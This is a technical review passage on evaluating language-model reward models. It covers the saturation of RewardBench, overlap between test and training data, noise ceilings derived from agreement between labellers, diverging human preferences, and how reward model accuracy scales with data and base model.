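| Area | Prompts | What is wrong with the rejected answers | INF-ORM 70B | Best Skywork-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors | 74.1% | 87.9% |
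| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a checkable instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 41.9% | 67.8% |
| Maths | 183 | They reach a wrong result | 69.9% | 83.1% |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that they should refuse | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | 90.3% | 99.2% |
| Ties | 102 | They are not among the several right answers | 86.2% | 83.9% |
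| Average | | | 76.5% | 86.5% |

Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. INF-ORM, for example, fell from 95.1% to 76.5%. Part of the drop comes from harder material. Few earlier tests measured how well reward models judge whether a response follows precise instructions, and most of the leading models scored below 50% on this.

Another part of the drop comes from the four-answer format. A reward model fails an item if any of the three wrong answers scores higher than the right one. A model that fails 23.5% of items has lost between one and three of the three comparisons on each failed item, so its accuracy on individual pairs could be anywhere from 76.5% to about 92% (treating the Ties score as ordinary accuracy). INF-ORM may therefore have been only 3 points worse on pairs than on RewardBench, or nearly 19 points worse. The lower score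 leaves more room for better models to stand out, but it is a poor measure of how much harder the material is.

The room for improvement also differs by area. The best Skywork model has almost nothing left to gain on Focus and Safety, which make up a third of the total score. Future gains on RewardBench 2 will have to come mostly from the other four areas, and an average over all six will understate them.

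The factuality labels also deserve some caution. Malik and colleagues had two language models judge the answers, dropped the roughly 30% of cases where the models disagreed, and checked a sample by hand. This removes many doubtful items, but if both models made the same error, the wrong label would remain. By contrast, the team checked every maths and safety item by hand and used programs to check whether answers followed the precise instructions.

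### Gains that did not carry over

Before training their own models, the researchers behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared the RewardBench scores of 31 leading open reward models with their averages on seven newer tests. Besides RewardBench 2, the newer tests included:

- RM-Bench, which uses answers that differ in small details, such as a single wrong fact, and varies their style so that the wrong answer is sometimes the more polished one.
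- RMB, which covers 49 kinds of everyday task and tests both helpfulness and harmlessness, with labels from GPT-4 that people checked.
- JudgeBench, which asks for the correct answer to hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code.
- PPE, which has one part with 16,000 choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, and another with questions whose answers can be checked.

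As RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to more than 90%, the average score on the newer tests sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. A few models from the paper's full results show how large the differences were. The last column gives the average score on RM-Bench, RMB, JudgeBench and the two parts of PPE.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Five other scores |
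|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 80.8% | 45.5% | 64.6% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 84.7% | 62.9% | 65.0% |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | 93.1% | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 94.4% | 76.7% | 56.8% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1% | 76.5% | 68.9% |
| Best Skywork-V2 | 97.8% | 86.5% | 87.1% |

QRM-Gemma-2-27B beat Starling by almost 14 points on RewardBench and by 31 on RewardBench 2, but scored about 8 points lower on the other tests. Across the 24 earlier scalar models in the full results, RewardBench scores correlate at 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores but at only 0.31 with the average of the other five tests. Without QRM-Gemma-2-27B, the second correlation rises to 0.57. Even so, RewardBench scores predicted results on its successor much better than results on tests by other teams.

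This is partly because these 24 models are all fairly good, and when scores cover a narrow range, small differences between tests can easily change the order. Malik and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 or more between RewardBench and four other tests, including their own. But their 17 models scored from 22% to 89% on RewardBench, and included some deliberately trained on reversed labels. RewardBench can therefore still distinguish bad reward models from good ones, but its ranking of models that score above 90% is much less reliable.

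Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had highly similar training data, so their similar scores are much weaker evidence of a ceiling than similar scores from 16 independent efforts would be. Several teams tried new loss functions or other changes on the same 27-billion-parameter model, Gemma 2, but none of the variants beat the best version that used the ordinary method on average across the tests.

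The best Skywork model, in the last row of the table, scored 2.7 points higher than INF-ORM on RewardBench and 18 points higher on the average of the other five scores. It is still a scalar reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, and its developers attribute the gain to more and better-curated data. The earlier models had therefore stagnated on the newer tests at a level well below what those tests could measure. On RewardBench, where scores were already near the top of the scale, the same model's improvement appeared small.

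### Wrong labels and training overlap

Lambert acknowledged in Interconnects that the RewardBench data contained bugs. If about 95% of the labels are correct, as Wang estimated, a model that scores 97.8% must agree with more than half of the wrong ones. (The calculation is approximate, because the overall score is an average over groups of different sizes.)

Such a high score has several possible explanations. The estimate of 95% may be too low. The model may have learned a regularity that also produced the wrong labels, such as a difference in style between answers from different sources. RewardBench's creators warned of such misleading regularities in its reasoning items. The model may also have seen some of the test material in training. Under either of the last two explanations, a rise from 95% to 98% would not mean that the model had become a better judge.

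Training data could plausibly overlap with RewardBench because the benchmark is public and took its prompts from existing datasets that people also use for training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a prompt in any of the tests it used, using an existing script for removing RewardBench material from preference datasets. About 23% of the flagged pairs were false alarms, which implies that most were real overlaps. A second search for shorter matches, in the answers as well as the prompts, found no further cases. These checks make copying an unlikely explanation for the Skywork scores, although a search for matching words can miss a paraphrase.

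Developers can also adapt to a test without training on it, by trying many versions of a model and keeping those that score best. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other teams' models than for their own, and suggested that developers may have tuned their models to the original version. This evidence is indirect, since the two groups of models differed in many other ways.

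### How to tell whether the test is at fault

A simple way to check whether a test can still tell reward models apart is to run it on models that are known to differ. The Skywork-Reward-V2 series includes models of several sizes trained on the same data. The 8-billion-parameter model scored only 0.3 points higher on RewardBench than the 4-billion-parameter model, 93.7% against 93.4%. It also scored higher on all six other tests, by 0.4 to 3.9 points. Some of those gains are small enough to be noise, but gains on all six tests suggest that the larger model is better. A team with only the RewardBench results could have concluded that model size had stopped helping.

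Test noise limits the differences such a check can detect. If two reward models both score about 95% on RewardBench and rank 90 of its pairs differently, a real difference in accuracy of less than about 0.6 percentage points would be hard to confirm.

Testing models on new pairs can show whether progress has stopped or the old test can no longer measure it. The new pairs should be of the same kind as the old ones, with carefully checked labels, and no developer should have seen them. If models that tie on the old pairs differ clearly on the new ones, the plateau was a limit of the old test. If scores drop sharply on new pairs that people find no harder, the old scores were probably raised by overlap with training data or tuning to the test. RewardBench 2 can't settle this on its own, because it changed the format and subject areas along with the prompts.

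The answers to a saturated test may still contain information that accuracy scores miss. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined how language models solved problems that they all got right. A language model compared these solutions in pairs and predicted performance on harder problems with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that used only the saturated scores. The method was less reliable in mathematics and science, where it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten periods. The study did not cover reward models, but researchers could compare the written judgements of generative reward models in a similar way. For scalar reward models, they would have only the size of the gaps between scores to compare.

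The pairs that all the leading models get wrong give the most direct evidence of whether the models or the labels are at fault. At 97.8%, a model misses only about 65 of the pairs in RewardBench, few enough for several people to judge each one again without seeing the original label. If they agree that the label is wrong, the models were right. If they agree with the label, the models made a mistake that a better model could avoid. If they disagree with one another, the pair may have no correct answer.

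## How far disagreement among labellers caps accuracy

When people disagree about which response in a pair is better, no reward model can match all of their labels, so some errors would remain however good the data and the network were. The third premise of the ceiling argument is that the remaining errors do not come from such disagreement. Checking this premise requires estimating how accurate a perfect predictor would be on the same labels.

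### From the agreement rate to the ceiling

Let $p$ be the share of labellers who prefer the first answer in a pair. A reward model sees the prompt and the answers but not the labeller. The best it can do is to give the more popular answer the higher score, which matches a randomly chosen labeller's choice with probability max(p, 1−p). The average over all test pairs is the noise ceiling:

$$C = \mathbb{E}[\max(p, 1-p)]$$

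Measuring $p$ takes many labels per pair, and most preference datasets have one or a few. Papers more often report the agreement rate $A$, which is how often two independent labellers choose the same answer. They both choose the first answer with probability $p^2$ and both choose the second with probability $(1-p)^2$, so

$$A = \mathbb{E}[p^2 + (1-p)^2]$$

The two quantities are easier to compare through the majority's margin, $d = |2p - 1|$, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. In terms of the margin,

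$$C = \frac{1 + \mathbb{E}[d]}{2}, \qquad A = \frac{1 + \mathbb{E}[d^2]}{2}$$

Since $d$ lies between 0 and 1, $d^2$ is never larger than $d$, and so the ceiling is at least $A$. The average of a square is also never smaller than the square of the average, so $\mathbb{E}[d]$ is at most $\sqrt{2A-1}$. Together these give

$$A \le C \le \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

If two labellers agree on 68% of pairs, the ceiling on accuracy lies between 68% and 80%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If every pair splits labellers 80 to 20, two labellers agree with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and the ceiling is 80%. If labellers are unanimous on 36% of pairs and evenly split on the other 64%, two labellers again agree on 68% of pairs (36% plus half of 64%), but the ceiling is 68% because even a perfect predictor can only guess on the evenly split pairs.

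Real data probably lie between these extremes. Meta's helpfulness reward model for Llama 2 was much more accurate on pairs that labellers marked as clearly different than on pairs they found nearly equal. Part of that gap may come from the model's own weakness on close pairs, but the gap still suggests that margins vary a good deal, which puts the ceiling below the upper bound. If margins were spread evenly between 0 and 1, labellers would agree on 66.7% of pairs and the ceiling would be 75%. At that rate of agreement, the bounds would allow a ceiling anywhere from 66.7% to 78.9%.

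### Why a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The ceiling on accuracy in predicting one labeller's choices is therefore between 72.6% and 83.6%. The reward models predicted these labellers' choices with 72.4% accuracy, so they may have been close to this ceiling or as much as 11 points below it.

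The ceiling depends on who does the labelling. A second group of labellers, whose choices were not used in training, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, which puts the ceiling for that group at 86.9% at most.

Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers about 63% of the time, on roughly 320 test comparisons. The ceiling on accuracy in predicting crowdworkers' choices is therefore at least about 63%, because a researcher cannot predict those choices better than the best possible predictor can. An upper bound of 75.5% would also follow if both labellers came from the same pool, but here the crowdworkers might agree with one another almost perfectly while the researchers apply different standards. The crowdworkers had also written the messages themselves, so they knew what they wanted from the reply, while a researcher reading the conversation later could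 only guess.

In the same comparison, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained only on crowdworkers' labels. The example of the 80–20 pairs suggests how this can happen. Each labeller takes the minority view on one pair in five, so two labellers agree only 68% of the time. A reward model trained on many labellers' choices can learn to predict the majority view every time, and it then agrees with each labeller 80% of the time.

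A good reward model should therefore be able to match the labels more often than a person does. Bai and colleagues' models scored 86% on a small test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, on which another team had reported an average human score of 75%. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), a test for reward models that judge generated music, reports that people who labelled its test pairs for musicality a second time matched the original labels on 75.2% of pairs, while its reward model matched them on 78%. The developers made this comparison to check that the model's accuracy was not unrealistically high. If both sets of labels came from similar people, the ceiling could be as high as 85.5%, so a score of 78% is not suspicious.

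The same caution applies when a model agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other. In *HREF* (2024), a test of how well language models follow instructions, four people judged each pair of responses. The test's best automatic method, built on GPT-4 Turbo, agreed with them 67.4% of the time, compared with 67.0% agreement between one person and the others. The noise ceiling may be well above both figures, so their closeness does not show that the method had reached it.

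### Predicting one labeller or a majority

The ceiling so far applies to predicting a single labeller's choice. Many datasets instead treat the majority of several labels as the right answer, which then depends less on who happened to judge the pair. If 80% of labellers prefer one answer, a majority of three will favour it 89.6% of the time. A majority is no easier to predict than a single label when labellers are evenly split. The table shows the effect of majority labels on the two sets of pairs with the same 68% agreement rate.

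| Test label comes from | Ceiling if every pair splits 80–20 | Ceiling if 36% are unanimous and 64% evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| One labeller | 80.0% | 68.0% |
| Majority of 3 | 89.6% | 68.0% |
| Majority of 5 | 94.2% | 68.0% |
| Majority of 25 | almost 100% | 68.0% |

A team that suspects its test labels are limiting measured accuracy can collect more labels for the same pairs and score the model against the new majority labels. If accuracy rises, random variation in the old labels was lowering the model's score. If accuracy doesn't change, either the contested pairs have no stable majority or the model mispredicts which answer the majority prefers.

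Extra labels are expensive, and more of them are needed where individual ratings are unreliable. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared people's ratings of text and audio. It found that moderately reliable audio preferences would take three times as much annotation, and preferences with good agreement would take nine times as much.

Confusing the two targets can make a model look closer to its limit, or further from it, than it is. In *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had three travel experts judge each of 1,468 pairs of itineraries, and two experts agreed 71.7% of the time on average. The researchers assumed, as the upper bound does, that every expert is equally likely to err on every pair, and calculated a ceiling of 83.9%. Their scoring method agreed with the experts on 60.3% of pairs, which they corrected for noise to 68.9%. But the labels in that comparison were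 majority votes, and the researchers had dropped pairs without a majority. Under their own assumption, such a vote would be right about 96% of the time, so the correction should have been much smaller, and the method was further from its limit than the corrected figure suggests.

### Estimating the ceiling from repeated labels

With several labels per pair, a team can try to measure the ceiling directly instead of bounding it. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, proposed a very simple estimator for any task with two possible labels. If $c_i$ is the probability of the first label for item $i$, the lowest error that any classifier could achieve is about

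$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(c_i, 1 - c_i)$$

and the noise ceiling is one minus this. The estimator needs neither a trained model nor the items themselves. It is correct on average when the $c_i$ are the true probabilities, but in practice they are usually shares of a handful of votes, and a few votes tend to look more one-sided than the population they came from.

When labellers are evenly split on a pair, three labels all agree a quarter of the time and split two to one the rest of the time. The average majority is therefore 75%, even though a perfect predictor could do no better than chance on that pair. The next table gives the estimated ceiling for the same two sets of pairs.

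| Labels per pair | Every pair splits 80–20 (true ceiling 80%) | 36% unanimous, 64% evenly split (true ceiling 68%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| 25 | 80.0% | 73.2% |
| 50 | 80.0% | 71.6% |

With two or three labels per pair, the estimate is always (1 + A)/2, whatever the mix of pairs. Such data provide no information about the ceiling beyond the agreement rate, and the estimate exceeds the upper bound unless labellers always agree. For the InstructGPT labellers, the estimate would be 86.3%, but the upper bound is 83.6%. At least four labels per pair are needed to tell the two sets of pairs apart, and even then the difference is slight. Four labellers would be unanimous on 41% of pairs in one set and 44% in the other.

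Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) bounded this bias in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*. They proved that, on average, a limited number of votes can only make the minimum error look too small, and hence the ceiling too high. The bias shrinks in proportion to the number of labels per item for clear-cut items, but only in proportion to the square root of that number for items near an even split. For a set of easily recognised images with about 50 labels each, their bound on the bias was 0.3 percentage points, compared with 56 under the earlier theory. The bias shrinks more slowly for preference pairs, because so many of them are close to an even split.

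Ushio and colleagues also considered probabilities that a person or a language model states outright. Calibration alone does not make these probabilities sufficient for estimating the ceiling. If the order of the answers is random, a judge who says 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated, and the estimator would put the ceiling at 50%. Using a calibrated reward model doesn't solve the problem, because the average probability it gives to its preferred answers equals its own accuracy. The estimator would therefore place every calibrated model exactly at the ceiling. Ushio and colleagues showed that isotonic calibration, which keeps the ranking of the stated probabilities and adjusts their values to fit observed labels, does work if that ranking is correct.

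The repeated labels must also come from people who judge under the same conditions as the original labellers. In one image dataset, the original labellers saw full-sized pictures, while the people who repeated the labelling saw shrunken versions. The repeated labels were more uncertain, and the estimated minimum error was higher than the actual error of a leading classifier.

Work on recognising emotions in text shows most clearly how much the choice of estimator can matter. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) studied a dataset with an average of 3.4 annotators per text and a classifier that made errors on 38.8% of texts when the emotions were grouped into seven classes. The uncorrected estimate of the minimum error was 25.8%, but an estimator designed for small samples gave 39.1%, slightly more than the classifier's actual error.

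Estimates of the unavoidable share of the classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the estimator and the treatment of careless labels. The same classifier could therefore appear far from the ceiling or already past it. The only claim that held across estimators was that at least about a third of the error was unavoidable. The dataset contains emotion labels rather than preference pairs, but preference datasets seldom have more labels per item, so claims that a reward model has reached its noise ceiling are open to the same doubt.

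Sometimes the gap between a model's accuracy and the estimated ceiling is too large to be explained by error in the estimate. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had five professional designers judge each comparison of generated graphic designs. A small network trained on their choices reached 61.1% accuracy, against an estimated ceiling of 74.1% for predicting one designer. With only five labels per comparison, the ceiling could be off by several points, but the network had covered less than half the distance from guessing to that estimate. The designers' judgements of typography and spatial accuracy also contained roughly twice as much shared signal as their judgements of colour harmony.

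### Taste, vague prompts and mistakes

Bradley–Terry training treats disagreement as random variation around a common preference. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined this assumption in two datasets where several people had judged each pair. Preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which had four annotators per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which had three to five. These figures understate how often people chose differently, because they exclude pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

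The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs and classified the apparent causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Apparent cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A 356-word or a 53-word answer on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headed sections in a comparison of two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Vague task | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" leads one answer to describe itself and the other to act as a server | 20% | 22% |
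| Aesthetic taste | Two nonsense-verse recipes for refried beans | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat for a newcomer | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | A subtle mistake that some annotators miss or think minor | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotation errors. The evidence is suggestive, but the samples were small and the researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators. An annotator who chose the longer answer might have a settled taste for longer answers, or might have decided in a hurry and would choose differently the next day. Showing the same people the same pairs again after a few weeks would help tell these apart.

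Inoshita's results suggest a larger role for carelessness in at least some tasks. Fitting a simple model of annotators who sometimes answer at random lowered the estimated minimum error for recognising irony from about 21% to 14%, nearly the same as for offensive language. Much of the extra disagreement about irony therefore looked like annotation noise. The result depends on the model's assumption that carelessness has a recognisable pattern, which is hard to check with about five annotators per text.

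Disagreement is especially common where a prompt has many good answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sorted short English questions that people had asked a chatbot and classed about three quarters as open-ended. For 50 open-ended prompts, they collected 25 judgements on each of ten pairs of responses per prompt. Annotators were widely divided on many pairs, and on some they split almost evenly across all the available options.

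The correlation between the annotators' ratings and the scores of six reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench was lower on pairs where people disagreed and on pairs of similar average quality. Some of this drop is unavoidable. Among responses that people rate almost equally, the average ratings vary little, so even small errors in a reward model's scores reduce the correlation. The finding still matters for training, because a reward model that gives two equally liked responses very different scores will push the policy towards one of them for no good reason.

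For a reward model that sees only the prompt and the answers, taste and carelessness limit accuracy alike. Either could lie behind flat results on tests of subjective preference, such as those of the large-scale WorldPM experiments. The remedies differ, however. More careful labelling reduces carelessness, a clearer prompt reduces disagreement over what the user wanted, and neither does anything about taste. (Mislabelled training pairs are a separate matter, since they can hold back a model without changing the ceiling of the test.)

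### Reward models that predict a spread

Some researchers have changed the reward model so that it represents disagreement. Instead of a single score, it gives each answer a normal distribution with a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$. The predicted probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that some people love and others hate gets a large $s$, while one that everybody finds mediocre gets a small one.

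Zhang and colleagues trained such a model on all the individual labels, including ties and the strength of each preference. It was about as accurate as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels, scoring 66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref and 68.4% against 68.3% on HelpSteer2. But it was better at picking out the pairs on which people strongly disagreed. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1, it scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, while the ordinary model scored 0.46 and 0.48. The ordinary model's scores for the two responses differed about as much on contested pairs as on agreed ones.

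The lack of any gain in accuracy is expected from the definition of the ceiling, because knowing that a pair splits people 55 to 45 doesn't reveal which side the next labeller will take. A predicted spread is still useful, for example for finding contested pairs so that developers can handle them separately. Zhang and colleagues used a related model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a test of chatbots, and read the 50 that it rated most divisive. In 21 of them, some responses complied with a request and others refused it, and another eight had vague tasks. Removing such items raises a test's noise ceiling, but the test then no longer measures accuracy on contested cases.

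Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of a reward model's means and standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves every predicted probability unchanged. To fix the scale, they use an existing reward model or a language model to give each answer two rough labels, one for whether its quality is above a low threshold and one for whether it is above a high threshold.

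The method raised accuracy on RewardBench but hardly at all on real people's choices. A 3-billion-parameter network trained with it on MultiPref, using quality labels from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 80.4% on RewardBench, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 71.7%. On the part of PPE that consists of Chatbot Arena users' choices, the method scored 58.2% and the Bradley–Terry model 59.3%. With another training set, HelpSteer3, the gains were 4.4 points on RewardBench and 0.5 on PPE. Without the added labels, modelling the spread made little difference on either test. The gains on RewardBench may therefore come mainly from the information about quality in the language model's labels, which helps on pairs with a clearly better answer and much less where users' tastes differ.

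### Telling the model who is judging

Differences in taste between labellers limit a reward model's accuracy only when the model has no information about whose taste it is predicting. Suppose half of all labellers like short answers and half like long ones. On 40% of test pairs, the answers differ mainly in length, and 90% of each group choose the length they like. On the other 60%, the groups have the same preference, and 90% of labellers choose the same answer. A reward model that doesn't have the labeller's group as an input can do no better than chance on the length pairs, so its ceiling is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%. Adding the group as an input raises the ceiling to 90%.

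A team whose reward model had levelled off at 74% could add pairs, enlarge the network or change the architecture without any effect, and then gain up to 16 points by recording who made each choice. In this case the third premise of the ceiling argument is false as it stands, because even a better judge could not have worked out from the prompt and the answers which answer the labeller preferred. But the errors are still predictable from who the labeller was, which the team had left out of the data.

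Telling the model who is judging can never lower the accuracy ceiling, and it raises the ceiling only when it changes which answer the model should pick. Suppose there are two equally large groups of labellers, and 90% of one and 60% of the other prefer the same answer. The model should pick that answer for both groups, so the ceiling for that pair of answers is 75% with or without the extra information.

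The usual objection to personalised reward models is that they need many labels from each person, though the number depends on how strong and how varied people's tastes are. In the example, one earlier choice on a length pair is enough to identify a new labeller's group with 90% reliability, which raises accuracy on such pairs from 50% to 82%. Three choices raise it to about 88%. If only 60% of each group chose the length they like, identifying a person's group with 90% reliability would take about 40 choices, and the gain in accuracy on those pairs could never exceed 10 percentage points. Real people also differ in many ways at once, and most of their choices give little information about any one of these differences.

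There is less evidence from real users than the number of proposed methods suggests. Fang and colleagues list several approaches that use people's demographic details, group membership or past choices. But according to Zhang and colleagues, work before theirs had relied on simulated disagreement, in which researchers choose the tastes and how common each one is. Such simulations can make people look as easy to sort as the two groups in the example. The finding that accuracy rose with data and model size on PRISM is more relevant, because that dataset contains real people's preferences. However, that finding doesn't establish how many choices a new user would have to make.

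The workers who label training data also differ from users in how much a developer can learn about each person's tastes. At one stage of Bai and colleagues' project, about 20 crowdworkers had produced some 80% of the data, probably thousands of choices each. A developer could learn those workers' tastes in detail and still know almost nothing about a new user who has not compared any answers.

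## Which judgements improve with scale

A reward model can stop improving at one kind of judgement while it keeps improving at another, and an average over both can look like a plateau. This matters for the fourth premise of the ceiling argument, that neither more or better data nor a larger model would remove the remaining errors. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), mostly from Alibaba's Qwen group, trained reward models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. They used up to 15 million preference pairs, far more than the early learning curves did, and tested the models on twelve sets of comparisons.

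### Preferences from forum votes

Paying people to label 15 million pairs would have been too expensive, so the team used votes from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each question, they drew two answers with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes, plus one if the asker had accepted the answer) and treated the one with more net votes as the chosen answer. They trained ordinary scalar reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss, using each pair only once.

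The choice of forum made a large difference. With 800,000 pairs from each source and the same 7-billion-parameter base model, the model trained on StackExchange pairs scored 84.4% on RewardBench, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. The topic mattered much less. A model trained only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics site scored 83.3%, and it predicted the choices of Chatbot Arena users just as well as the model trained on the full mixture.

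*CodeScaler* reports a similar transfer between topics. Its 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained only on code, beat a general reward model of the same size by 4.9 points on the mathematics part of RM-Bench and by 2.4 on the chat part. The chat part tests for factual errors, so the gain on it is weak evidence that the model predicts taste better.

### Planted flaws, right answers and preferences

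Wang and colleagues measured log loss on the test pairs as the training data grew. The results differed sharply between three groups of tests.

| What the test asks for | Test sets | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a planted flaw | Three sets, with inserted factual errors or with well-written answers that are off-topic or incomplete | Loss falls | Loss falls | Loss falls |
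| Picking the right answer | Six sets on code, mathematics, expert knowledge and precise instructions | No improvement on any | Slight improvement on some, worse on others | Improvement on all six |
| Predicting a preference | Choices by Chatbot Arena users, by HelpSteer2's trained annotators and by GPT-4 | Loss levels off or rises | Loss levels off or rises | Loss levels off or rises |

The loss on the planted flaws followed a power law, falling by about the same percentage each time the number of training pairs doubled. Earlier research had found that reward models often give high scores to polished answers that are wrong or irrelevant. Wang and colleagues suggest that this weakness may come from too little training data.

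Accuracy can improve steadily and still be low. One of the six tests with right answers, GPQA, is a set of very hard science questions on which guessing scores 50%. Even after further training on ordinary preference pairs, the 72-billion-parameter models scored no more than about 63% on it.

On one safety test, as the models trained on more data, the loss fell for the smallest model, levelled off for the middle one and rose for the largest. The likely cause is a growing preference for refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a video game. The models' ability to recognise harmful requests did not decline in the same way.

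The topic of a prompt is a poor guide to which of these patterns will appear. In *DualEval* (2026), one reward model matched people's choices on 87.5% of mathematics comparisons but 74.2% of generic ones. In *RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well reward models adapt to different stylistic preferences, the order was reversed. Scalar reward models reached 73.1% on chat, while one that scored 67.7% on writing scored 65.9% on reasoning. Reasoning prompts are relatively easy to judge when people choose the correct answer, but can be hard when the label depends on style.

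### Capacity limits

On the tests with right answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a capacity limit, a plateau that a larger or better-pretrained base model would overcome with the same data. Training on millions more pairs did not improve the small model on any of the six tests, but the same pairs improved the largest model on all six, so they contained information that the small model could not use. A team with only the small model might have concluded that forum votes contain no information about correctness, or that scalar reward models cannot learn it.

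A team can test for a capacity limit by enlarging or replacing the base model while keeping the preference pairs and training method fixed. If accuracy rises, the old base model was limiting it, and the plateau is not a reason to change the method. If accuracy stays flat, the cause may still be the data, labels, test or method, or the new base model may have the same weakness as the old one.

When accuracy rises with model size, more data might also have helped, because both may be limiting accuracy. Varying both in the same study can separate their effects. In *WorldPM*, more pairs of the same kind did not improve the smallest model's results on the tests with right answers, so collecting still more would probably not have helped that model. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, both more comparisons and more parameters raised accuracy.

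Capacity here includes what a model has already learned as well as its number of parameters. A 72-billion-parameter language model has usually learned more mathematics and programming than a smaller one before it becomes a reward model, and it needs some of that knowledge to recognise a faulty proof. Comparing base models of equal size shows how much this prior learning matters.

### Changing the base model on the same data

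Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models while building RewardBench 2. The table shows the best result for each of four base models, all trained on the same two preference collections, which together contain about 350,000 pairs. After pretraining on general text, "Instruct" models were trained further to follow instructions and answer users.

| Area | Llama 3.1 8B, pretraining only | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct |
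|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 72.0% | 74.3% | 81.3% | 74.7% |
| Precise instruction following | 36.2% | 44.4% | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| Maths | 61.2% | 61.7% | 69.9% | 71.6% |
| Safety | 82.7% | 89.6% | 88.4% | 79.8% |
| Focus | 83.2% | 90.7% | 86.5% | 81.4% |
| Ties | 54.1% | 76.4% | 88.3% | 87.6% |
| Average | 64.9% | 72.8% | 76.1% | 73.3% |

Moving from the pretrained Llama model to the Instruct version of the same size raised the average score by 7.9 points. Making the Instruct model almost nine times as large added another 3.3. The larger model scored higher only on factuality, maths and ties, and slightly lower in the other three areas. Some of these differences are too small to take seriously, because 2.5 points on precise instruction following amounts to four prompts, and each column shows the best of several training runs.

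The Qwen model did about as well at maths as a Llama model with ten times as many parameters. Malik and colleagues point out that Qwen's Instruct models are strong at maths, and they found no clear effect on maths from the choice of preference data. But on another 8-billion-parameter base model, replacing one preference collection with the other raised factuality from 62.9% to 74.3% and lowered Focus from 93.7% to 71.3%. The same reward model could therefore be limited by capacity in maths and by data in factuality.

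In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) compared 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, training each on the same small preference dataset and testing it on RewardBench. Half of the leading entries on that test used a Llama 3 model, but within each of three size ranges, the best alternative scored 3% to 14% higher than the Llama model in relative terms.

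The choice of base model made little difference to accuracy on ordinary chat items, where all 40 reward models scored between about 90% and 95%, but it made more difference on harder ones. When Ahrabian and colleagues replaced the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B with Tulu 3 SFT, a version trained on example answers, accuracy rose from 53.7% to 70.8% on the harder items and from 93.9% to 95.3% on the ordinary ones.

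The two studies got different results for later stages of training. Tulu 3 SFT has two successors, one trained further on preferences and the other also with reinforcement learning. In Ahrabian and colleagues' experiment, the RewardBench scores of reward models built on the three fell with each stage, from 84.2% to 81.6% to 80.2%. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, the corresponding scores on RewardBench 2 were 68.2%, 68.7% and 68.7%. The experiments used different tests and different amounts of preference data, so neither result shows which stage is best in general.

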